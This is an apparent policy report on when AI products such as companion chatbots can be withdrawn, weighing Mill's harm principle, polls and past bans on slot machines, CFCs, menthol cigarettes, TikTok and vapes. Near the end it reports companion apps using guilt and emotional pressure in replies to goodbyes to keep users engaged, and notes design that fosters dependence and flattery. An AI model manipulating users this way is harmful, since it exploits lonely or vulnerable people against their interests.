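Many users are children, and Mill explicitly excluded them from the principle. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) reports that two thirds of American children in that age group had tried an AI chatbot by March 2026. Some of them may not use one regularly, but no provider of a general chatbot can assume that all its users are adults.

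Defenders reply that this justifies protecting children but not taking the service away from adults. Some oppose a ban even for children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" and argues that blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

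The narrower reply, that adults should keep the service, is convincing if the provider can tell adults from children. Otherwise, somebody has to accept either that some children will keep access or that adults will lose it. The Chinese companies that removed custom characters for everyone accepted that adults would lose access.

Dependence is a harder problem because it affects adults. If someone talks to an AI companion for five hours a day and cannot stop, choosing to open the app is weak evidence of what they want on reflection. Mill did not think a person's choice always settled the matter. He argued in *On Liberty* that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. He also accepted that restrictions on sellers who profit from drunkenness could be justified, because those sellers have an interest in encouraging it.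 A company that earns more when lonely people talk for longer has a similar interest in encouraging dependence.

Defenders of a companion app can argue that being attached to it doesn't make users incompetent to decide for themselves. People spend long hours on novels, religion and difficult relationships, and we don't conclude that they need a regulator to choose for them. Closing the app also does the most immediate damage to the people who depend on it most. Both points have some force, but neither helps a user who has repeatedly tried to stop and failed. Surveys of attachment don't show how many companion users are in that position, because happy users are attached too.

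### Users who wish that nobody used the product

The second premise seems safe to assume for ordinary chatbots. Most people who pay for a product presumably expect to be better off with it, and the software developers who turned down paid work that had to be done without AI clearly valued AI. But someone can choose a product and still wish it did not exist.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked each student how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and then what they would pay, or need to be paid, if everyone taking part at their university gave it up too. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later pick an offer at random and make it only to students whose answers implied they would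 accept.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| One user leaves and everyone else stays | User needs $55 | User needs $47 |
| One user leaves and some others probably leave too | User needs $39 | User needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves (current users' answers) | User would pay $24 | User would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves (answers from users and non-users) | Student would pay $43 | Student would pay $9 |

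The average TikTok user asked for $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everybody to quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because being the only one without it is worse. Among Instagram users who would have preferred it not to exist, 76 per cent said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. When asked about a maps app, which has no social side, only 5 per cent of students wanted a world without it.

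The popularity of products like these does not show that their users are better off. One user cannot escape the trap by leaving, so a rule that applies to everyone could give people something they want but cannot get alone.

Defenders can point out that users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. By the same measure, 40 per cent of TikTok users and 54 per cent of Instagram users did not want everyone to leave, and a ban would overrule them. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60 per cent put a negative value on having it on campus for those four weeks. Some of that 60 per cent may have wanted only a month's break. Students are also unusually exposed to what their classmates are doing. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that a broad ban for adults makes sense, and prefer changes to the features that make non-users feel left out. Some of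 them have founded a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in one of the remedies they discuss.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI. An AI companion works equally well if nobody else has one, so the fear of missing out probably explains little of its use. A trap is more likely where people compete. A student may wish that nobody wrote essays with a chatbot but use one because the rest of the class does, and a freelance translator may feel the same about rivals who use AI. Researchers could test this with the same experiment, by offering a whole class money to give up chatbots for a month. Until then, the possibility of a trap is a good reason to doubt that popularity proves benefit, but it is not evidence that AI users want a ban.

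### When other people are harmed

The third premise does not hold at all for some AI services. The person shown in a fake nude never chose to use the app, so Mill's principle allows a ban on nudification apps. The American order against Fable 5 was also based on possible harm to outsiders, in this case victims of cyberattacks.

Most of the direct harm from AI companions falls on the user, but relatives can suffer too, as when parents lose a child to suicide or a husband stops talking to his family. Mill considered a similar case, a drinker who fails to support his family, and argued that society may punish the neglect but not the drinking. Defenders of AI companions can likewise argue that people should be held responsible for what they do to others, and that the service should be left alone. This works reasonably well when a parent neglects a child, but it doesn't help parents whose child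 has died, because no later penalty can undo the harm.

The harm principle also requires some limit on what counts as harm. Many people are disgusted by the idea of a stranger having a romance with a machine. Mill would not count that disgust as harm, but an economist might. In García-Jimeno's draft, each voter bears a cost from other people's drinking that depends on the voter's moral views. The draft quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that, formally, a person's dislike of factory smoke on their land looks no different from their distaste for other people's religion. If disgust counts, a large enough majority can justify a ban on almost anything. That is a strong moral reason to exclude disgust, though the mathematics works whether or not it is counted.

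The argument from choice is therefore strongest for adults who use an ordinary chatbot for themselves, and it fails for nudification apps. For companion apps for adults, its strength depends mostly on how common serious dependence is. Even where the argument succeeds, it is a stronger objection to a government ban than to a company withdrawing its own service. OpenAI had no general duty to keep supplying GPT-4o, so the #keep4o campaigners needed a different argument, such as that the company had broken its promises.

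### Why people obey a ban they disagree with

People often obey laws for reasons other than fear of punishment. When the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents in the 1980s, he found that those who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, even after allowing for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities had treated people fairly, and less on whether they had got the result they wanted. Someone who argued against a ban on AI companions and lost may therefore accept it if the hearing seemed fair.

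People can also learn from laws what others consider wrong. Dunlea and Heiphetz, in a paper on moral psychology and law, argue that this helps people coordinate even when they disagree. For example, seat belt use in the United States rose from 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent after states required it, although the police rarely caught anyone without a belt. But most drivers already accepted that crashes were dangerous, so the law did not have to change their minds about much.

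There is little sign that Prohibition persuaded people who saw nothing wrong with drinking. García-Jimeno's supplement covers the years before the national ban, when only some states were dry. In dry cities, arrests for drunkenness fell further when neighbouring states also went dry. If the law had simply made people want less alcohol, the neighbours' laws should not have mattered. Drinkers seem to have cut down because alcohol was harder to get, though the pattern disappears in the smaller sample of 66 cities.

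Disagreement over Prohibition also weakened its enforcement. According to García-Jimeno's draft, a judge in dry Oklahoma said that no candidate for sheriff could win if voters knew he meant to enforce it. Juries were lenient, and courts held "bargain days" on which offenders pleaded guilty in return for a small fine. Federal prosecutions for alcohol offences rose from just over 100 per million people in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up 80 per cent of all federal criminal prosecutions. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and 13 other states followed, which left enforcement in those states to a small federal agency.

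Closing a hosted AI service takes much less public agreement, but agreement still affects what users do next. People who think a chatbot is dangerous are less likely to look for a reseller or download a private copy, and more likely to discourage their friends from doing so. Authorities and companies lose this help when they don't explain the closure. Doubao's notice, for example, gave users no reason to avoid a substitute with the same fault.

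### What the polls show

Polls in the United States and Canada show strong support for keeping children away from some chatbots. Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* reports that the pollster Leger surveyed 1,848 people in Canada in May 2026, and 69 per cent supported age restrictions on chatbots such as ChatGPT for children under 16. Parents of children under 16 were somewhat more likely to oppose the restrictions than other respondents were (27 per cent against 20 per cent). Sixty per cent of all respondents doubted that online platforms could enforce the limits, and almost 40 per cent worried that a ban would keep young people from useful tools.

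American answers are even clearer when the question mentions sex or romance. MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* describes a February 2025 survey of more than 2,000 voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules. Eighty-two per cent agreed with barring under-16s from chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* reports that 93 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 96 per cent of Donald Trump voters opposed sexualised chatbots for children, as did 92 per cent of people aged 18 to 34. Such large majorities are believable, but they may be overstated because few people would tell a pollster that they want sexual chatbots for children.

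There is less evidence about adults. In the survey that MacKenzie describes, 61 per cent said it was unacceptable for companies to offer romantic or erotic chatbots at all. This is a moral judgement about companies, and some of those people might still oppose a law against it. A poll on pornography shows how much support can fall when a restriction covers everyone. Change Research's *Voters Back Some Digital Blue Laws for Minors but Not Others* (2026) surveyed 2,006 registered American voters in July 2026 about blocking access to it online:

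| Voters | Support a block for under-18s | Support a block for all ages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 50% |
| Democrats | 69% | 38% |
| Independents | 73% | 48% |
| Republicans | 82% | 62% |

The gap between the parties is 13 points for children and 24 points for all ages. If opinion on AI companions is similar, a government could find broad agreement on an age limit and then lose much of it by extending the ban to adults.

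Some of the strongest supporters of restrictions would give up the least. Support for the under-18 pornography block rises from 67 per cent among voters under 35 to 83 per cent among those 65 and over. The *AI Companion Poll* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 38 per cent of Americans aged 30 to 49 used AI as a companion, compared with 14 per cent of those 65 and over. These figures include people who use ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT for social or emotional purposes, so the share who would lose a partner or close friend is much smaller.

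People also tend to prefer limits to bans when a pollster offers both. National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) found that 11 per cent of American parents wanted to ban screens in the first years of school, while 78 per cent wanted to limit them. The parents split 46 to 41 on whether AI helps or hurts. The poll is only a rough guide, because the group campaigns against school bans and asked about screens, not chatbots at home.

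### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Two people who disagree about banning an AI companion may disagree about facts, such as whether users become lonelier. They may agree on the facts but value an adult's freedom differently. Or they may agree that somebody should act but disagree about whether it should be the government.

Evidence can settle many of the factual disputes. Researchers could randomly pay some companion users to stop for two months and compare their loneliness with that of users who carried on. This would show the effect of a temporary break, at least among people willing to take part. Learning how many users become seriously dependent would take longer, and only an actual withdrawal would show where they go. Even good evidence may not persuade everyone. In a theoretical model, Anesi and Bowen (2025) show that people's worldviews can adapt to the policies around them,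 to the point where they deny that a problem exists. Voting, especially anonymous voting, generally makes this denial worse. Unlike García-Jimeno's voters, who learn from results, the voters in this model can avoid learning. Better information also does not always bring people together, as the counties that moved further towards Prohibition show.

A disagreement about values can look like one about facts, because "harmful" is a more respectable complaint than "disgusting". To separate the two, MacCoun, a researcher on vice laws, imagines a drug called Rhapsodol, which produces half an hour of beautiful visions and leaves no detectable change in the user. Anyone who would still ban it objects to something other than lasting damage. One could also ask people whether they would ban an AI companion that left its users healthy, sociable and free to stop. In MacCoun's research, moral outrage explained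 a reversal in people's judgements, but their views about harm to users and others did not.

People's values can still change, though not necessarily because of evidence. Esade's *How moral philosophy can explain political polarization* describes a study in which both liberals and conservatives became less willing to ban practices they opposed, such as abortion or marijuana, after reading arguments for moral relativism. They had learned nothing new about the effects of those practices. Evidence can help indirectly by showing the consequences of acting on a value, as the murders of the 1920s did, but it can't settle how many murders voters should accept in exchange for less drinking.

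The question of who may decide is partly legal, and courts can answer that part. Anthropic raised the question when it asked for a statutory process for blocking releases. Canadians disagree about which level of government should regulate access to social media. In the Leger poll, 55 per cent wanted the federal government to do it and 24 per cent preferred the provinces. Research can show which procedures people consider fair and which they are likely to obey, but it cannot show that a majority has the right to remove something a minority values. Companion users are a minority in every age group the Elon poll surveyed.

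## What did successful withdrawals have in common?

Norway removed its slot machines in 2007, most of the world stopped making the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, Canada banned menthol cigarettes between 2015 and 2017, and India blocked TikTok in 2020. People who think a government can take away a popular product cite cases like these, while those who doubt it usually cite Prohibition. Legal supply ended almost completely in all four cases, but the effects on use and harm varied much more, and some of the original studies found weaker results than the bans' reputations suggest.

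### Norway's slot machines

In 2001 more than 100 private operators ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway's shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. The research institute SINTEF's *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits* shows that yearly stakes on the machines rose from 8.6 billion kroner in 2001 to 27.8 billion in 2005. The 2005 stakes came to about 6,000 kroner per inhabitant, although players lost much less because they staked some of their winnings again.

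Norway's government decided to give a state company, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly on gambling machines. The private operators fought the decision through every level of the courts and lost. While the case was running, the government stopped the machines from accepting banknotes, and in July 2007 the operators had to remove them. From 2009 Norsk Tipping installed new terminals, about one for every five old machines. Players needed a personal card, which let the company enforce a limit on losses.

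*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) used telephone surveys of 2,000 people a year to estimate how many had gambled in the previous twelve months. The share who had used slot machines or the new terminals fell from 18.7 per cent in 2005–2007 to 1.5 per cent in 2008–2013. Meanwhile, the share gambling on foreign websites rose from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent, in bingo halls from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, and on online games such as casino and bingo from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent. Even if nobody was in more than one of these groups, the increases would total about two percentage points, against a fall of 17. In the two years with known response rates, at most one person in ten answered the surveys, but this matters less for a change so large.

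These figures count people and not money. A few heavy gamblers who moved online could have gone on losing as much as before, so the evidence on harm is less clear:

- Calls to the national gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008.
- *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 former machine players through 2007. They gambled less often after the ban and had fewer problems.
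- SINTEF's own surveys found that 0.7 per cent of people had a gambling problem in 2007 and 0.8 per cent in 2008. The numbers were so small that the rate would have had to halve or double for the change to be statistically significant.
- A broader measure, which includes people at moderate risk, fell from 5.5 per cent in 2005 to 3.6 per cent in 2008 and 3.0 per cent in 2013. It was back at 4.5 per cent in 2019.

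Survey methods changed over those years, so the last set of figures is only a rough guide. Still, most of the evidence suggests that harm fell for several years. It later rose as more Norwegians gambled on their phones, which removing machines from shops could not prevent.

SINTEF also interviewed 29 people who said they had, or had once had, a gambling problem. Of the 22 who had played the machines, five had stopped before the ban, nine stopped or cut down considerably because of it, and eight moved to online slot machines, bingo or poker and gambled as much as before or more. All the interviewees had volunteered through newspaper advertisements, so these proportions are not a reliable guide to problem gamblers in general, but the ban did help some of the worst-affected players and did not help others.

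### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, powered spray cans and filled plastic foam with bubbles. In the late 1980s the world made roughly a million tonnes of them a year. Few consumers knew they were buying CFCs, and even fewer cared which gas their refrigerator used.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries ended most CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. A few chemical companies made almost all CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but in 1988 it promised to stop production, and it stood to profit from selling the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

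The CFC phase-out is the strongest success of the four. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, so they do not have to rely on what producers report. Concentrations have been falling for decades. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

The withdrawal had problems, though. In the 1990s smugglers supplied the gases to Americans who wanted to refill old car air conditioners. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions dropped again after the discovery. Some of the replacement gases also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

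### Canada's menthol cigarettes

Canadian provinces began to ban menthol cigarettes in May 2015, and a federal ban covered the rest of the country from October 2017. *Analysis of Wholesale Cigarette Sales in Canada After Menthol Cigarette Bans* (Chaiton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) found that legal menthol sales fell to zero in every province. Menthols had made up only about 5 per cent of the Canadian market, and people who smoked them could still buy ordinary cigarettes in the same shops.

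The surveys of what menthol smokers did after the bans are small. *Evaluating the impact of menthol cigarette bans on cessation and smoking behaviours* followed 138 menthol smokers from 2016 to 2018. About 59 per cent switched to other cigarettes, 21.5 per cent quit and 19.5 per cent said they still smoked menthols. *Illicit cigarette purchasing after implementation of menthol cigarette bans in Canada* (Chung-Hall, Fong and colleagues, 2023) checked the brands that people named and found that only 10.5 per cent had a menthol brand. Many of the others had been smoking ordinary cigarettes and calling them menthols.

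Carpenter and Nguyen (2021), in *Intended and Unintended Effects of Banning Menthol Cigarettes*, compared Canadian provinces with and without a menthol ban and found no evidence that the bans changed overall smoking rates. Young people smoked more non-menthol cigarettes instead, and adults bought more of their cigarettes on First Nations reserves, where shops often sell untaxed cigarettes to outsiders illegally.

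The two findings on quitting are more consistent than they seem. According to the review *Tobacco use behaviors in response to menthol restriction*, 14 per cent of non-menthol smokers quit over the same period, so the ban may have led an extra 7.5 per cent of menthol smokers to stop. If menthol smokers were about 5 per cent of all smokers, that is fewer than four in every thousand smokers, a change that a national survey could easily miss.

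The dispute over the reserves is harder to settle. Chung-Hall and colleagues found no increase in purchases there, and they object that Carpenter and Nguyen counted all cigarettes when the ban affected only one in twenty. But their own test for menthols included only nine people, too few to show that nothing changed. Four of the nine bought on reserves both before and after the ban.

Chaiton and colleagues estimate that total legal cigarette sales fell by 4.6 per cent, which looks too large for the ban alone. If menthols were 5 per cent of sales and 59 per cent of their smokers switched to other legal cigarettes, total sales should have dropped by about 2 per cent. The margin of error runs from 1.0 to 8.2 per cent, so the true figure may be close to 2 per cent. Some of the measured fall may also be sales that moved to the reserves, because the data leave out part of the illegal trade.

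Some quitters probably started again too. The same review reports that 24 per cent of daily menthol smokers in another Canadian study had quit after one year but only 12 per cent after two.

### India's TikTok ban

India blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, during a military standoff with China. TikTok had about 200 million users there, according to an Associated Press story quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After India Banned TikTok?*. The government made the block permanent in January 2021, as S&P Global reported, and India has since banned more than 500 Chinese apps.

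Google and Instagram copied TikTok's format within months. *India's Tryst with TikTok*, from ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, concludes that Instagram and YouTube gained most from the ban and that Indian start-ups failed to build a successful replacement. Frontline, an Indian magazine, reports that in 2021 people in India posted about six million short videos a day on Instagram, compared with 2.5 million on the Indian app Moj. Cellit puts the increase in daily time on Instagram at 2.3 times, though this is a rough figure.

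India's ban therefore succeeded if its purpose was to keep a Chinese company away from Indians' phones and data, which was the government's stated concern. It probably did little to reduce the time people spent watching short videos, but the government had not set out to do that, so the ban doesn't show whether a country can overcome its addiction to an app.

India's TikTok ban hurt users most when the replacements suited them poorly. ISAS reports that performers from villages and small towns had found audiences on TikTok that they could not rebuild elsewhere. Yet i-D's *How India's TikTok ban has displaced its 200M users* describes many displaced users who supported the ban, including a musician with almost two million followers who said that "nothing comes before the nation".

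### Australia's vapes

Since October 2024, only pharmacies have been allowed to sell vapes in Australia. They may stock only tobacco, mint and menthol flavours, and disposable vapes are illegal. Australia withdrew vapes from ordinary shops but kept a limited legal supply for people trying to stop smoking.

The results on supply are dismal. The *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025), from the official who coordinates action against the illegal trade, estimates that 95.7 per cent of the vape market was illegal. Agencies seized 7.5 million vaping products that year, about 14 times the number of vapes that entered the country legally. The market estimate comes from a survey of 4,000 nicotine users in March 2025, only five months after the pharmacy rule took full effect, when sellers were still selling stock they had built up beforehand. The illegal share may have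 changed a good deal since then.

Teenagers nevertheless vaped less. Cancer Council's *Turning the Tide on NSW Teen Vaping* (2026) surveyed about 700 people aged 14 to 17 in New South Wales every six months. Its table shows that the share who had ever vaped fell from 28.6 per cent in April 2024 to 20.1 per cent in October 2025. (The text gives the first figure as 29.6 per cent, apparently by mistake.) The share who had vaped at least 100 times fell from 6.4 to 2.6 per cent, with no sign of a move to cigarettes. Nationally, Cancer Council's *“Gross”, “Cringe” and “Just not cool”* (2025) reports a smaller fall from an earlier peak, from 18 per cent in early 2023 to 15 per cent in 2025.

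It is uncertain how much of this the pharmacy rule caused. New South Wales ran lessons and advertising campaigns against vaping at the same time. Before the change, about 84 per cent of teenagers who had taken more than a few puffs said vapes were at least "quite easy" to get, and afterwards about 85 per cent did. Fewer said they were "very easy" to get, however. Vaping also seems to have become less fashionable, as the share of all teenagers who thought it was common among people their age fell from 61 to 48 per cent.

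A third set of figures looks much worse but is weak evidence about the vape law. The Australian Bureau of Statistics report *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026) uses traces of nicotine in sewage to estimate that Australians consumed almost 40 per cent more nicotine in 2025 than in 2017, while the population grew by 14 per cent, and that 80 per cent of it came from illegal sources. Most of the illegal nicotine came from cigarettes. Tax had almost tripled the price of legal cigarettes, and nicotine consumption was already rising before the pharmacy rule began.

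In September 2026 the majority on an Australian Senate committee recommended wider legal vape sales, modelled on New Zealand's, and blamed the pharmacy rule for the black market. Labor and Greens senators dissented, according to Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026), a report on a vaping news site. The majority relied on the 95.7 per cent estimate, which was then about eighteen months old.

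### The cases side by side

| Withdrawal | Demand beforehand | What users turned to | Measured result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines, Norway, 2007 | Almost a fifth of people played in a year | Little at first, then card-based terminals and online games | Players down from 18.7% to 1.5%, problem gambling lower for several years | Private machines stayed away, but problems had risen again by 2019 |
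| CFCs, worldwide, from 1987 | About a million tonnes a year | Other gases | Production almost ended, ozone layer recovering | Decades, with one large breach |
| Menthol cigarettes, Canada, 2015–2017 | About 5% of the market | Mostly ordinary cigarettes | Legal menthol sales at zero, some extra quitting, no visible change in overall smoking | Some quitters probably relapsed |
| TikTok, India, 2020 | 200 million users | Instagram and YouTube | App blocked, viewing of short videos probably little changed | Permanent since 2021 |
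| Vapes outside pharmacies, Australia, 2024 | Illegal sales worth A$1.6 billion a year | Illegal vapes | 95.7% of the market illegal, fewer teenagers vaping | Under political attack after two years |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Not measured | VPNs, perhaps Copilot | Small or no loss of output, depending on the study | Four weeks, until OpenAI made changes |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 0.1% of users a day | Newer ChatGPT models | Model unavailable, effect on harm unknown | Still gone in early December 2026, almost ten months later |
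| Fable 5, June 2026 | Three days old | Older Claude models | Unavailable worldwide | 19 days, until Anthropic made changes |
| Custom characters, China, July 2026 | Over 8 million on Doubao in 2024 | Companion apps | Gone from three assistants, effect on use and harm unknown | Still gone in mid-October 2026, three months later |
| DeepNude, 2019 | Over 95,000 active users | Pirated copies, later web apps | Official download gone, copies within days | Copies survived |

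Six conditions could explain why some of these withdrawals worked better than others: the product had few suppliers, the suppliers complied, users had an acceptable substitute, few users were dependent on the product, most people agreed that it did harm, and the ban covered the other places where users could get the same thing. Only the CFC phase-out clearly met all six.

### Suppliers that a government can find

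The CFC ban fits the idea that a product is easy to ban when it has few suppliers. Governments had to win over only a small number of chemical companies, whose factories were too large to hide.

Norway does not fit this pattern, because it had more than 100 operators. But a slot machine is heavy, needs electricity and earns money only where the public can see it, so an inspector could find every one by walking round the shops. How easy the product is to find seems to matter more than how many operators there are. Being easy to find is still not enough if stock is cheap to replace. Australian shops sell illegal vapes over the counter and inspectors visit them, but a shopkeeper who loses a box can soon buy another. The ITEC Commissioner adds that penalties are lower than for other smuggled goods.

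Compliance made the difference in Norway. The operators fought for years in court and then obeyed the judgment, so the state never had to track down 19,000 machines. But a company can obey a ban and still sell its customers a replacement with the same fault. In Canada, cigarette makers stopped selling menthols on time but kept many of the customers. *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban*, a review, describes a study of packs in Ontario in which blue became the most prominent colour and the word "smooth" replaced "menthol". After a similar ban in the Netherlands, *Illicit purchasing and use of flavour accessories* found that about 70 per cent of the smokers who still named a menthol brand were using a replacement of this kind.

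### What a substitute has to be

Refrigerator owners accepted the new gases because their food stayed just as cold. TikTok's audience accepted Instagram almost as easily. Both cases support the idea that a good substitute makes a withdrawal last, because few people who have one bother to evade the ban.

A substitute can also satisfy users without reducing harm. Ordinary cigarettes suited most menthol smokers and were just as deadly. Canada's limits on flavoured vapes may have moved some users to a more harmful product. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) estimates that the limits raised cigarette sales by 9.6 per cent. In Australia, by contrast, the legal vape is the safer product, but many users ignore it because they want fruit flavours and disposables. The ITEC Commissioner found that price did not seem to drive the illegal vape trade,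 because the pharmacy products were not comparable. To reduce harm, a substitute has to satisfy users and lack the fault that led to the ban.

Norway managed for a while without any close substitute. Between July 2007 and the arrival of the new terminals in 2009, bingo halls were almost the only places on land with similar games. During that time, helpline calls were close to their lowest. Apparently, many people had played because there was a machine beside the supermarket checkout, and they did not miss it enough to look for another.

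### Dependence and constant temptation

Consumers put up little resistance to the CFC phase-out, partly because CFCs aren't addictive. By contrast, when South Africa banned cigarette sales in 2020, smokers paid three times the normal price.

Norway's slot machines are the hardest case to fit to this condition, because some of their players were badly addicted. Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reports that most Norwegians who sought treatment for gambling had played the machines before the ban. Yet about half of the heavy users in SINTEF's study cut down or stopped. Some said they could now go out in public without being tempted by the machines. Their problem seems to have depended on encountering the machines every day, while the other heavy users were willing to seek out gambling.

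The Australian figures may show the same division. Teenagers who vape at parties may stop when their friends no longer have vapes to share, while nicotine-dependent adults find the shops that still sell them. However, the surveys question a new group of 14- to 17-year-olds each time, so some of the regular vapers of 2024 had grown too old to be included and may not have quit.

### Agreement about the harm

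Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. In Norway, the removal of slot machines also had the support of some former players. Over half of the 35 people in SINTEF's 2009 survey who had once played every week were pleased that the machines had gone. The sample is very small, but their view resembles that of the students who would have paid for everyone at their university to leave TikTok.

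Agreement that vapes are harmful did not keep Australia's black market small, and teenagers who vaped still found vapes easy to buy. About 80 per cent of teenagers in New South Wales called vapes unsafe before the change and 81 per cent afterwards, so that belief can't explain why vaping fell.

India shows that people can support a ban without agreeing that the product harms its users. The musician who backed the government was thinking about the border dispute with China. Such support may last as long as that dispute does, and would be hard to win for a ban on a domestic chatbot.

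### The places users can turn to

A partial ban can fail when the same product stays within reach. South Australia cut the number of gambling machines each venue could have, and gambling revenue rose, according to the review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*. Most gamblers noticed the reduction, but only a minority said they gambled less. Norway removed the machines from all shops at once, so players could not switch to a machine in another shop.

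The wording of a ban can also leave gaps. Canada banned menthol as an ingredient, while the European Union banned only a noticeable menthol flavour. *Smoking prevalence and purchasing of menthol cigarettes since the menthol flavour ban* reports that a third of Dutch menthol smokers said they still smoked menthols afterwards, compared with a fifth of Canadian ones. The difference suggests that banning the ingredient works better, though the surveys were not identical.

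Norway also complicates this pattern, because foreign gambling websites stayed open throughout and hardly benefited at first. Few people could gamble on their phones in 2007. The withdrawal covered enough of the market that year but not a decade later, even though the law on slot machines had not changed.

### Why five cases can't prove six conditions

There are more conditions than cases, so some pattern will always fit. The conditions also tend to occur together. CFCs had cooperative producers, good substitutes and almost no dependent users, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most. The Norwegian ban is more informative because it worked fairly well with several conditions missing, but it is a single case, and comparable ones are scarce. In the Nordic Welfare Centre's *Increased accessibility leads to greater harm*, a researcher counts only four studied examples of a place restricting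 gambling.

Choosing famous examples further biases the comparison. In *'They ban products, don't they?'*, Bjarnason cites asbestos and leaded petrol to answer the claim that nobody can ban AI. These examples do show that harmful products are sometimes banned. But as with CFCs, the public wanted what the product let them do, such as drive a car, and did not mind losing the harmful ingredient. A list of memorable successes also leaves out bans that failed with little notice and harmful products that no government dared to ban.

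*Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to advanced AI research, draws on a wider list of examples, from nuclear fission to hairdressing licences. Most of these only limit who may supply something, and the public can still get it. The page also argues that a ban on developing more powerful AI could leave today's chatbots running. If so, the ban would avoid most of the difficulties discussed here, because people would not miss products they had never used.

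Governments also judged success differently. India judged its ban by who owned the app, Canada by how many people smoked, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol by the state of the atmosphere. Canada's ban would count as a complete success by India's standard, since the product it named disappeared from legal sale.

### Which conditions hold for AI products?

A hosted assistant such as ChatGPT meets the conditions on supply. A few companies run the largest assistants, they are easy to find, and so far they have obeyed orders within hours or days. Most users can switch to a rival at once, and most probably don't depend on any one assistant. The Fable 5 order showed that a government can switch off an assistant even though people disagree about whether these products are harmful overall. But an order against one company leaves its rivals open, so, as in India, the named product would probably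 disappear while the activity continued.

AI companions look more like Australian vapes. The large companies comply, but there are many small apps, and some operate from abroad. Attached users don't accept a substitute with a different personality, and a safer companion that refuses romance may appeal to them as little as a mint-flavoured vape. People broadly agree about protecting children, but much less about adults. A withdrawal would probably work best on people who talk to a companion because an app they already use offers one, just as Norwegians played the machine by the checkout. It would do least for people willing to search for a new one, who are likely to include the most dependent users.

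An open-weight image tool fails the conditions on supply, because no order can remove every copy. CFCs posed a milder version of this problem, because the old gas stayed in people's refrigerators after production ended. But refrigerators wear out, while a model file can be copied forever. When such a tool is used to make fake nudes, it also has no acceptable substitute. Nobody knows how many of its users depend on it. The only condition it clearly meets is agreement about the harm, which gives governments support for acting against the companies that help people reach the tool.

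## When is a partial withdrawal better than a full one?

A partial withdrawal takes a service away from some users, or removes one feature, and leaves the rest running. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) argues that many proposed American "bans" on AI companions are partial withdrawals. The bills would stop children from using chatbots that simulate human companionship. Adults would keep their access, and everyone could still use other bots, such as one that answers questions about a phone plan. Bernstein calls the bills recalls because a company could offer its companion to children again after making it safe.

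Bernstein sees three kinds of harm from companions: they lack safeguards against topics such as suicide, their design encourages dependence, and children who confide in them get less practice with other people. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it, but a software company usually does not. Bernstein wants new companions to need approval too. No American agency can force a recall of companions already in use, and Bernstein wants one that can. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and Bernstein thinks makers cooperate because they know an agency could force them.

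The brief also explains that one company cannot easily act alone, because a companion that flatters users less and lets them leave will hold their attention for less time, and its maker will lose users to rivals that keep the old design. A rule for every company removes that disadvantage. There is some evidence that making it harder to leave holds users' attention. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Julian De Freitas's analysis of 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, in which 37.4 per cent of the replies used guilt or other emotional pressure. A follow-up study found that these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That does not show that they keep customers, though, and some users may dislike the pressure enough to leave.

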